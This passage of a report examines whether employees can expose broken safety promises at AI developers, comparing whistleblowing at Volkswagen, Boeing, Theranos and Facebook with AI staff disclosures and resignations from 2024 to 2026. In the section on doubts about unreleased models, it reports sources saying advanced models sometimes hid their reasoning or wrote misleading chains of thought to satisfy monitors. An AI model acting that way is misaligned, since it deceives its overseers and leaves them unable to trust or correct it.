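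These differences weaken most of the other groups that expose fraud, because auditors check accounts, short sellers need a share price that will fall, and regulators need a rule to enforce. Employees would therefore probably expose a larger share of known AI breaches than of known frauds, but fewer breaches would become known. For example, if developers broke 100 promises, ten breaches became known and employees exposed six of them, employees would have exposed 60% of the known breaches but only 6% of all breaches.

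A secret training run would leave a trail in the accounts, even if a skipped test did not, because somebody has to pay for the electricity and chips. A broken commitment could also become fraud if the company lied to investors about it. Some of the alleged securities frauds began this way. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, fixed prices with its rival Christie's, and its shareholders then sued because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on the arrangement.

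Outside evaluators could eventually provide a rough equivalent of the Andersen test. If evaluators with full access found many more breaches than came to light at developers without them, the difference would suggest how much normally stays hidden. The comparison would be much weaker, though, because Andersen's clients did not choose their extra scrutiny or see it coming, while Anthropic invited its evaluators in. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, compared with the 2,757 companies in the Andersen study.

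## How long did exposure take at Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos and Facebook?

Counts of fraud cases give a typical duration, but they don't show who knew before exposure or why the news stayed inside the company. Court filings, official reports and testimony provide those details for four famous cases: Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the false claims of the blood-testing company Theranos, and Facebook's private research on how its products affect users. At all four companies, some staff knew about the problem well over a year before the public did.

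These four cases are not a representative sample. People remember them because the harm was large, and, like the fraud counts, they exclude wrongdoing that nobody caught or that stopped after a quiet complaint. They show what can delay exposure, but their average delay is not a meaningful estimate of how long exposure usually takes.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers could not design an engine that would attract buyers and also meet the stricter limits the country was introducing on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting exhaust gases. Instead they wrote software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the fixed pattern of speeds in the official laboratory test. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test but emitted up to 35 times the legal limit on the road. This account comes from the statement of facts in the Department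 of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2017, so nobody disputes the main dates.

The first objection came at the start of the scheme, on 17 May 2006, when an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, which came from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, existed only to beat the test and could not go into the American engine in that form. That autumn, junior engineers took their objections to a head of engine development, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In July 2012, engineers looking into broken exhaust parts told two other supervisors that the software was probably the cause. Both supervisors ordered the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it. Staff at a Berlin engineering firm, half-owned by Volkswagen, had also worked on the software. In nine years, none of these people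 told American regulators.

Outsiders found the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars this way. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the laboratory.

Volkswagen staff learned the results in March 2014 and spent the next 17 months explaining them away. In April a task force told a supervisor how much the company would be fined per car if regulators found the software. In October employees gave the California Air Resources Board several false explanations. The board ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and American regulators eventually threatened not to approve the 2016 models.

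On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script that would have concealed the cheating at the next day's meeting with the board. One employee ignored it and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test stand than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency announced it on 18 September. Germany ordered a compulsory recall in October. The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen* dates the $2.8 billion American criminal penalty to 21 April 2017, almost eleven years after the first email.

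The employee who broke ranks was brave, but he was confirming what the road test had already given regulators strong reason to suspect. Volkswagen had spent a year and a half blaming the measurements on driving patterns and technical faults, so the regulators still needed someone to tell them why the numbers differed.

The admission also covered only part of the cheating. Audi had used similar software in larger engines. In March 2015 its staff assured California's regulator that those engines were clean, and the regulator approved them the next day. On 2 November, six weeks after the scandal broke, Volkswagen publicly denied that the larger engines had any forbidden software. On 19 November, Audi admitted to the federal agency that they did.

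### Boeing

The 737 MAX, which American regulators certified on 8 March 2017, had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, gives the details.

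Boeing employees had raised the weakness years earlier. In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. On 15 November 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague in an instant message that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator. He had earlier told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS would operate only in rare conditions, and he now wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

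The Justice Department later said that a conspiracy to deceive the FAA began that month, and in January 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility in a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion. The message is less conclusive than it sounds. Forkner's lawyers argued that he was describing a simulator fault, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

His message stayed private for almost three years. Boeing gave it to prosecutors in February 2019 and to the FAA that October, when it also reached the press. MCAS became public sooner, because Boeing had to explain the Lion Air crash. On 10 November 2018, Boeing described the software to airlines, and many 737 MAX pilots heard of it for the first time.

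Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory near Seattle, separately emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018, urging him to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson met him in July and left the company in August, but production continued. After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board. He testified publicly at a House hearing on 11 December 2019.

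Pierson's warning came four months before the first crash, but it concerned workmanship, not MCAS, and nobody has established that workmanship contributed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part that the airline's mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. Ethiopian investigators blamed production defects for the sensor failure in the second crash, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

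No Boeing employee is known to have taken the MCAS problem to an outsider before the first crash. The House committee launched its inquiry after the second crash, heard from many whistleblowers and collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed its own employees' safety concerns about MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee listed a "culture of concealment" and pressure to keep up production among five main causes.

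The four months between the crashes matter most here. By mid-November 2018 the FAA, the airlines and the newspapers all knew about MCAS and the sensor. The FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions to their manuals, but it did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019.

### Theranos

Theranos promised to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Its device, the Edison, never ran more than 12 kinds of test on patients' samples, and the company secretly did most of the rest on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, and Ramesh Balwani, the president, are serving long sentences for fraud. The appeal court upheld the convictions in February 2025 (Nguyen (2025), in *USA v. Holmes*). The fullest chronology is the U.S. government's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Prosecutors wrote it to win an appeal,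 but they tied each point to the trial record.

The earliest dated deception in the brief is from April 2010, when Holmes sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens three reports praising the device under the logos of drug companies that had not approved them. She admitted at trial that she had added the logos. Laboratory staff later learned how bad the device was, as the company hurried to start testing Walgreens customers. In the summer of 2013 scientists told Holmes that the device was unreliable, and she replied that she had promised the customer a launch. Several scientists resigned. Testing began that September, before Theranos had validated any test for patients on the device.

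Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, worked in the Theranos laboratory from October 2013 to April 2014. She testified that some of the Edison's tests failed half the time, according to Courthouse News. She raised the problem with colleagues and managers, and then with Balwani, who told her to process the samples and leave the testing problems to people better qualified. Tyler Shultz, another young employee, sent Holmes a detailed email about the same problems. His grandfather George Shultz, the former secretary of state, sat on the board. Cheung and Tyler explained their concerns to him over dinner (MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*), so a director knew of the allegations more than a year before any newspaper reported them.

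Shultz was also the first to complain outside the company. In 2014 he wrote anonymously to New York officials who ran a testing programme that included Theranos, alleging that the company ignored failed quality checks (Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016)). There was no visible result for more than a year. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, resigned in November 2014 because he felt under pressure to vouch for results he didn't trust, and he took steps to preserve evidence.

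By the spring of 2015, John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal was investigating Theranos. By May, Holmes and Balwani had identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as his likely sources, and Holmes tried unsuccessfully to silence them by threatening to sue. Later that year, Cheung reported the laboratory to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood testing. Federal inspectors arrived unannounced in August and September, and Carreyrou's article appeared on 15 October.

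Theranos had stopped using its own device by July, three months before the article. The prospect of exposure may have changed the company's behaviour, but regulators were also asking questions by then, and the brief gives no reason for the decision. Holmes kept lying after the article, claiming on live television that every test the laboratory offered could run on the device.

The official response took another nine months. Inspectors finished their visits on 20 November. In January 2016 CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report describing laboratory failings that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". On 18 March CMS threatened sanctions, including the loss of the laboratory's licence and a fine of $10,000 a day (Dark Daily, 2016). It imposed severe sanctions on 7 July, according to The Dark Report (2016). Meanwhile Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results that its device had produced in 2014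 and 2015.

### Facebook

No court has convicted Facebook in this case, and the chronology depends largely on the whistleblower's own account and the newspaper's reporting. Facebook's executives were accused of playing down, to the public and investors, harms that the company's researchers had found. In 2019, staff at Instagram, which Facebook owns, prepared a slide reporting that the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health.

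Frances Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019, on a team that worked on election misinformation. The company broke up the team soon after the American election of November 2020, and Haugen has said that this made her lose trust in Facebook. In December she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Over the next few months she searched the company's internal network, which gave thousands of employees access to one another's research and discussions, and copied tens of thousands of pages. She left in May 2021.

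The Journal began publishing its Facebook Files on 13 September, and the second article covered the research on teenage girls. By then Haugen had given documents to Congress and to the SEC, the securities regulator. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, each comparing the company's public statements with its internal findings. She revealed her name in a television interview on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

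Facebook disputed what the documents showed but never that they were real. It said the Instagram studies were small, and that on eleven of the twelve problems they covered, girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt. Within two weeks of the first article, Instagram paused its plans for a children's version.

Formal consequences took longer. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation that November, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over harm to young users. The SEC had still not announced any penalty.

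### The delays compared

The table shows the time from when the conduct began to when the main facts became public. The last four rows are calculated from the dates above them.

| | Volkswagen | Boeing 737 MAX | Theranos | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | May 2006 | November 2016 | April 2010 | 2019 |
| First insiders who knew | Engine developers, May 2006 | Two technical pilots, November 2016 | Holmes, April 2010; scientists by summer 2013 | Instagram researchers, 2019 |
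| First internal warning | 17 May 2006 | December 2015, about the design | Summer 2013 | 2019 |
| First insider report to an outsider able to act | 19 August 2015 | None known before the first crash | 2014 | By September 2021 |
| Publication | 18 September 2015 | November 2018 | 15 October 2015 | 14 September 2021 |
| First binding consequence | October 2015 (German recall) | 13 March 2019 (American grounding) | 7 July 2016 (federal sanctions) | None from the SEC by October 2023 |
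| **Start to insider report** | 9 years 3 months | – | About 4 years | About 2 years |
| **Start to publication** | 9 years 4 months | 2 years | 5 years 6 months | About 2 years |
| **First internal warning to publication** | 9 years 4 months | 2 years 11 months | Just over 2 years | About 2 years |
| **Publication to consequence** | 1 month | 4 months | 9 months | More than 2 years |

Some of these intervals depend heavily on the starting date. In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function might require more pilot training. Counting from then would lengthen Boeing's delay from two years to more than five. Counting from the first Walgreens patients, rather than the first false report to investors, would shorten Theranos's delay from five and a half years to about two. Facebook's starting date is the least clear, because research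 with an unwelcome result is not misconduct, and the alleged wrong is what executives said afterwards.

Volkswagen's scheme took nine years to expose under any reasonable choice of date. People objected to it early and it broke a clear rule, and those two facts alone should have made it easy to expose.

The row that starts from the first internal warning is the most useful for judging staff as a check, because it leaves out the time when only the culprits knew. The shortest time from that warning to exposure is about two years, and in every case managers received the warning and continued anyway.

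### Documents and testimony

Haugen is the only one of these insiders whose case rested on a large store of documents taken from the company, and the documents let her prove things she had never seen. After her testimony, Facebook pointed out that she had not worked on the research about teenagers and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. These objections would have badly damaged a witness who had only her memory, but they did little harm to Haugen because reporters and senators could read the researchers' own slides.

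Theranos was brought down mainly by testimony. Carreyrou told NPR that he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and described the two younger employees as corroborating sources (Michigan Public (2022)). Each had seen a different part of the laboratory's work, and each made the others harder to dismiss. According to the government's brief, prosecutors never had a working copy of the database that held the company's test results. Theranos gave them a copy they could not open and shut the original system down four days later, but prosecutors still won at trial. The appeal court found that some former laboratory directors had strayed into giving expert opinions, but that other employees had shown just as well that the technology failed (CBS News).

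Documents also mattered at Theranos. Shultz's email to Holmes became evidence that she had known about the problems, and Holmes conceded in court that the inspectors' report had vindicated him and Cheung. Creating a record of when a manager knew about a problem may be reason enough to send an internal warning, even if the manager ignores it.

Such records can disappear quickly. In the days before Volkswagen admitted the cheating, one of its lawyers made remarks that engineers took as advice to delete their files. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked the Berlin contractor to do the same. Investigators recovered many of them. Supervisors had also ordered employees to destroy the only written record of the 2012 meeting, so a whistleblower who could only describe it from memory would have had to hope that colleagues remembered it the same way.

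Boeing had plenty of documents, but they stayed inside the company until prosecutors and Congress requested them. By then the crashes had already happened, and the documents could only help explain them.

Haugen's method would be difficult at a frontier AI developer today. She relied on an open internal network, and Facebook restricted access to some of its internal discussions within weeks of the first articles. Compartmentalization leaves a whistleblower closer to Cheung's position, able to describe only her own work. Several people with partial knowledge could still speak to the same outsider, as they did at Theranos, but that takes more courage from more people, and Holmes identified the three who spoke at Theranos within months.

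### Tests from outside

Volkswagen is the only case in which a planned outside test uncovered the problem. The test worked because anyone could get hold of the product. The researchers could test three cars on the road with measuring equipment, without Volkswagen's permission.

Theranos's customers could also check its results, and some did without meaning to. One patient received a positive HIV result from Theranos, and two later tests showed that she did not have the virus. But a doctor may put a single wrong result down to bad luck, since every laboratory makes errors. Seeing the pattern required many results from the same machine, which only Theranos employees had until the inspectors came. The company also rigged its demonstrations for important visitors. The device in the room ran a program that did nothing, while staff tested some of the visitors' blood elsewhere on other companies'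 machines.

In Boeing's case, the first outside evidence was a crash. Outside researchers could study teenagers but lacked Facebook's data on what those teenagers did on the app.

Researchers can test a released AI model themselves, as they could a Volkswagen, and compare its behaviour with the developer's report. They could not do this with a model that the developer kept for internal use.

### Exposure and harm

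In all four cases, the harm began before exposure. When Volkswagen made its admission, Americans had been buying the cars since 2009, and about 585,000 cars in all had the software. Theranos had been giving patients unreliable results for two years. The teenagers in Instagram's research were already using the app.

The Theranos and Facebook disclosures probably limited later harm. Theranos closed its laboratory in late 2016, and the plan for a children's Instagram stopped. Volkswagen had to stop selling the cars and repair or buy back most of those on the road. In each case the harm was building up gradually, so even late exposure could prevent some of it.

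The 737 MAX, by contrast, carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident before a crash killed 189 people. Until the crash made the concern easy to believe, an engineer worried about the sensor could point only to a possible accident, and colleagues could reasonably answer that regulators had approved the design.

The same pattern would probably occur if an AI developer skipped safety tests, because each release without an incident would make the employee who complained look more mistaken.

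## What have AI staff disclosed in public since 2024?

AI staff have spoken out in public many times since 2024, mostly to warn about where the technology is heading. Only a few have described a particular promise that a company broke. The disclosure that most clearly changed a company's behaviour was one of the earliest and concerned employment contracts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for life. According to her summary, quoted in Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

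Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI backed down within days. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained more documents, which, according to Gizmodo, showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers giving the company power over former employees' equity. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's equity and said it was releasing former staff from the ban on criticism. Outsiders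 could not fully check the releases, because anyone the company had not released would still have been forbidden to say so.

The evidence was unusually good because Piper had signed documents and the company admitted that the clause was real. But OpenAI had not broken any of the shared commitments of 2023, which did not cover employment contracts. The discovery matters more as a sign that some former staff may have kept quiet in earlier years because speaking would have cost them most of their savings.

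Whistleblowers also took the contracts to the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 that referred to a formal complaint. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, says that the contracts blocked employees from taking AI safety concerns to federal regulators. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, a more serious charge than breaking a promise. It drew the attention of Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), who wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports.

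### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill this gap, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. They added that ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet covered by any law.

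The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns about risks to its board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
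4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once a company had an adequate one.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

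OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. That October, Anthropic added a promise to its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Both responses fell well short of the fourth principle, which matters most for proving a breach. An employee who is free to criticise can say that the company is careless, but to show that it skipped a required test, she would probably need to publish a test record that the company would treat as confidential.

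The letter itself was a warning. It did not accuse any company of breaking a safety promise.

### Accounts of broken promises in 2024

Some people who left OpenAI that year or spoke to reporters were more specific. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team, resigned in May. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune (2024) listed several troubles OpenAI had that month, including the news that it had not given the team the computing power it had promised.

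In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Because of the four-year period, the company could claim that the rest of the computing power would come later. But that claim would have been hard to believe after OpenAI disbanded the team within days of the resignations. No other developer had made a matching pledge.

Kokotajlo gave The New York Times another example in June. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to approve new models before release. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He had not witnessed this himself but had heard about it from others at OpenAI. Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it. This is the clearest case of a former employee revealing that an AI company had broken a safety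 rule, and it took about a year and a half to become public.

The report closest to a breach of a shared commitment came in July 2024, when The Washington Post published employees' claims that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The employees thought this fell short of what the company had promised the White House in 2023. OpenAI denied cutting corners. One member of the testing team said the schedule had been tight but a week was enough to finish the tests. The 2023 commitments require companies to test their models but do not specify for how long, so OpenAI could have met their literal terms even if the employees' account was entirely accurate.

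Few disclosures of this kind appeared in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in April, twelve former OpenAI employees supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in a court brief, where one of them accused Altman of lying to staff. In June, two non-profit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) describes as drawing on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts.

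### Resignations in 2026

In one week of February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic left and publicly warned of the risks, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). A staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July and, as its title indicates, was about the speed of development. Amodei's essay in September had almost the same title.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI. His posts on X drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.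 NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces the posts.

He was more careful in interviews. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but that he feared a system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to skip steps.

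A rival wondering whether Anthropic was keeping its promises would have found this mildly reassuring, because an insider who thought the whole enterprise reckless and had given up his unvested equity still reported no breach. But this is weak evidence, because he had worked there for only four months, and someone in pretraining would not necessarily know if another team had dropped a test before release.

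Coxon had also taken his concerns to his managers before he left, and had considered moving to a safety job (Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly and agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A senior employee could say this and keep his job because he revealed no secrets and accused nobody of breaking a promise.

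On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings by video link. When asked the chance of catastrophe, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she did not know, but that even 1% would be unacceptable. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part after Menin's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. Press accounts of the former employees' testimony mention no specific breach.

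David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. Of all the people who left in 2026, he was probably the best placed to know about one. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew what it had promised and what it told the public about its tests.

In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He deliberately set aside individual rules and blamed the company's culture. His most concrete claim was that, as far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Personnel records could confirm or refute that, but no shared commitment requires a developer to hire such people.

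His criticism was specific enough to persuade some insiders. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring its models more closely during training, and pausing training when it needed to slow down.

### Doubts about unreleased models

The November warnings came from more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, cited by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning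 or wrote a misleading chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them.

This bears directly on the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the developer's own thresholds. If the sources are right that the companies struggle to control these models in internal tests, the models may be close to those thresholds. But the sources named no threshold and gave no test result. Holding back a release would not break the promise, which might require it. A rival would need the test results to judge whether the companies should be training such models and using them internally.

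An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. It had already disclosed on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Inc. Russia notes that outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger is because the companies do not disclose the details of unreleased models.

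### Counting the disclosures

The table sorts the main disclosures by what they contained. Someone else might group them differently, for example by counting each resignation separately.

| Date | Disclosure | Specific or general? | Promise or rule at issue | Change at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | Specific, with documents | None about safety | OpenAI dropped the terms |
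| May 2024 | Computing power for Superalignment | Specific | OpenAI's own pledge | None known |
| June 2024 | Right-to-warn letter | General | None | Possibly Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement |
| June 2024 | Bing test in India | Specific, later confirmed | Private rule of OpenAI and Microsoft | None known |
| July 2024 | Complaint to the SEC | Specific | Securities law | None known beyond the May retreat |
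| July 2024 | Hurried tests of GPT-4o | Specific, disputed | White House commitments | None known |
| February 2026 | Safety researchers' resignations | General | None | None known |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | General | None | Unclear |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | General | None | Possibly the September pledges |
| October 2026 | Robinson's resignation | Mostly general | None | None known |
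| November 2026 | Doubts about unreleased models | General | Possibly the Seoul commitments | None known |

Five of the eleven disclosures were specific, and three of those concerned a safety promise or rule. Only the account of the GPT-4o tests involved a shared commitment, which was worded too loosely to determine whether the developer had broken it. None of the eleven clearly proves that a developer broke a promise its rivals were relying on.

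All five specific disclosures date from 2024. Later ones may be less specific because OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025, so fewer people could see enough to give details. Another possible reason is that staff's fears changed. Coxon and the sources of November 2026 were worried about accidents with much more capable future systems, which nobody could yet document. Developers may also have kept more of their promises, which the table cannot rule out.

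The disclosures that led most clearly to change were of documents. Anthropic's draft AI bill, for example, leaked in the autumn of 2026. It would have barred states from enforcing many of their own AI laws, and after fierce criticism Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The leak may not have come from staff, because Anthropic had been showing the draft to people outside the company. But because the text was public, Anthropic could not deny what it had written, and critics could point to the exact words they wanted changed.

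### Did the resignations change policy?

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks public pressure from staff has worked well given the modest effort behind it. He argues that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. OpenAI's retreat in 2024 fits this explanation well, because it was competing for researchers who could easily work elsewhere and would be reluctant to join a company that might take back their savings.

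The strongest support for his view comes from September 2026. Two days after Coxon's posts, BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that American lawmakers were calling for new rules. The next day Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for pacing and Altman agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

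Mowshowitz calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", meaning that many people already held the same fear privately and found it easier to speak once one of them had said it openly and the public had listened. This would explain how a post with almost no new facts could have a large effect. Readers mainly learned from it how many of the people building AI were frightened, and Hubinger's reply confirmed that.

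Other events could also explain the timing. Detailed reports on the attack on Hugging Face had appeared less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and Amodei cited that attack in his essay. Congress had also begun to act. Grassley had introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. Coxon probably sped up changes that were already under way, and without the attack his warning might have reached far fewer people. The companies responded mainly with new voluntary promises, which present the same verification problem as the old ones.

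The resignations were much less useful for checking promises. A researcher who gives up a large sum to speak shows that he believes what he is saying, which matters when critics suspect a marketing stunt. But this does not show that he is right, and a rival cannot learn from it whether the company ran its tests last month.

An employee who resigns also loses access. Coxon cannot see whether Anthropic keeps the pledges it made four days after he left, and what he knows about its methods will soon be out of date. The sources of November 2026 remained more useful as witnesses because at least some of them still worked at the companies and could in principle provide more detail, though their anonymity makes their claims harder for others to test.

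Robinson's case shows most clearly what the public loses when an employee leaves. Mowshowitz thinks a careful reader could already tell from the safety report Robinson wrote for GPT-6 Astra that something was badly wrong. If Mowshowitz is right, Robinson gave the public more checkable information in OpenAI's reports than in his resignation essay, and someone else will now decide what goes into the next report.

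## What happens when staff report to managers or to outside evaluators?

Workers who report misconduct often start with someone inside the company, as Coxon did before he left Anthropic. An internal report can stop a breach without publicity, but the company still decides what to do. Embedded evaluators could change that, because they can check an employee's claim and, under the best terms so far, publish what they find without the company's consent. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has made it less certain that staff will report to them.

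### Internal channels

Anthropic's reporting procedure is the one best suited to broken commitments. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. It also promised to protect staff who made reports from retaliation, and to let reports about the officer's own conduct go to the board. An engineer who saw a colleague skip a required test would know whom to tell, and would not have to show that anyone had broken a law.

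In the same month, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which covers misconduct in general, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, found in its summer 2025 safety index that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders, campaigned that year for the others to publish theirs. Outsiders can compare the rules in published policies, but can't learn from them how many reports a company receives or acts on.

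Anonymity also protects staff less than it seems to. If only five people knew that someone had switched off a safeguard, a manager who received an anonymous report about it would have five suspects, and could probably narrow them down by asking who had objected at the time.

### The warning before the Hugging Face attack

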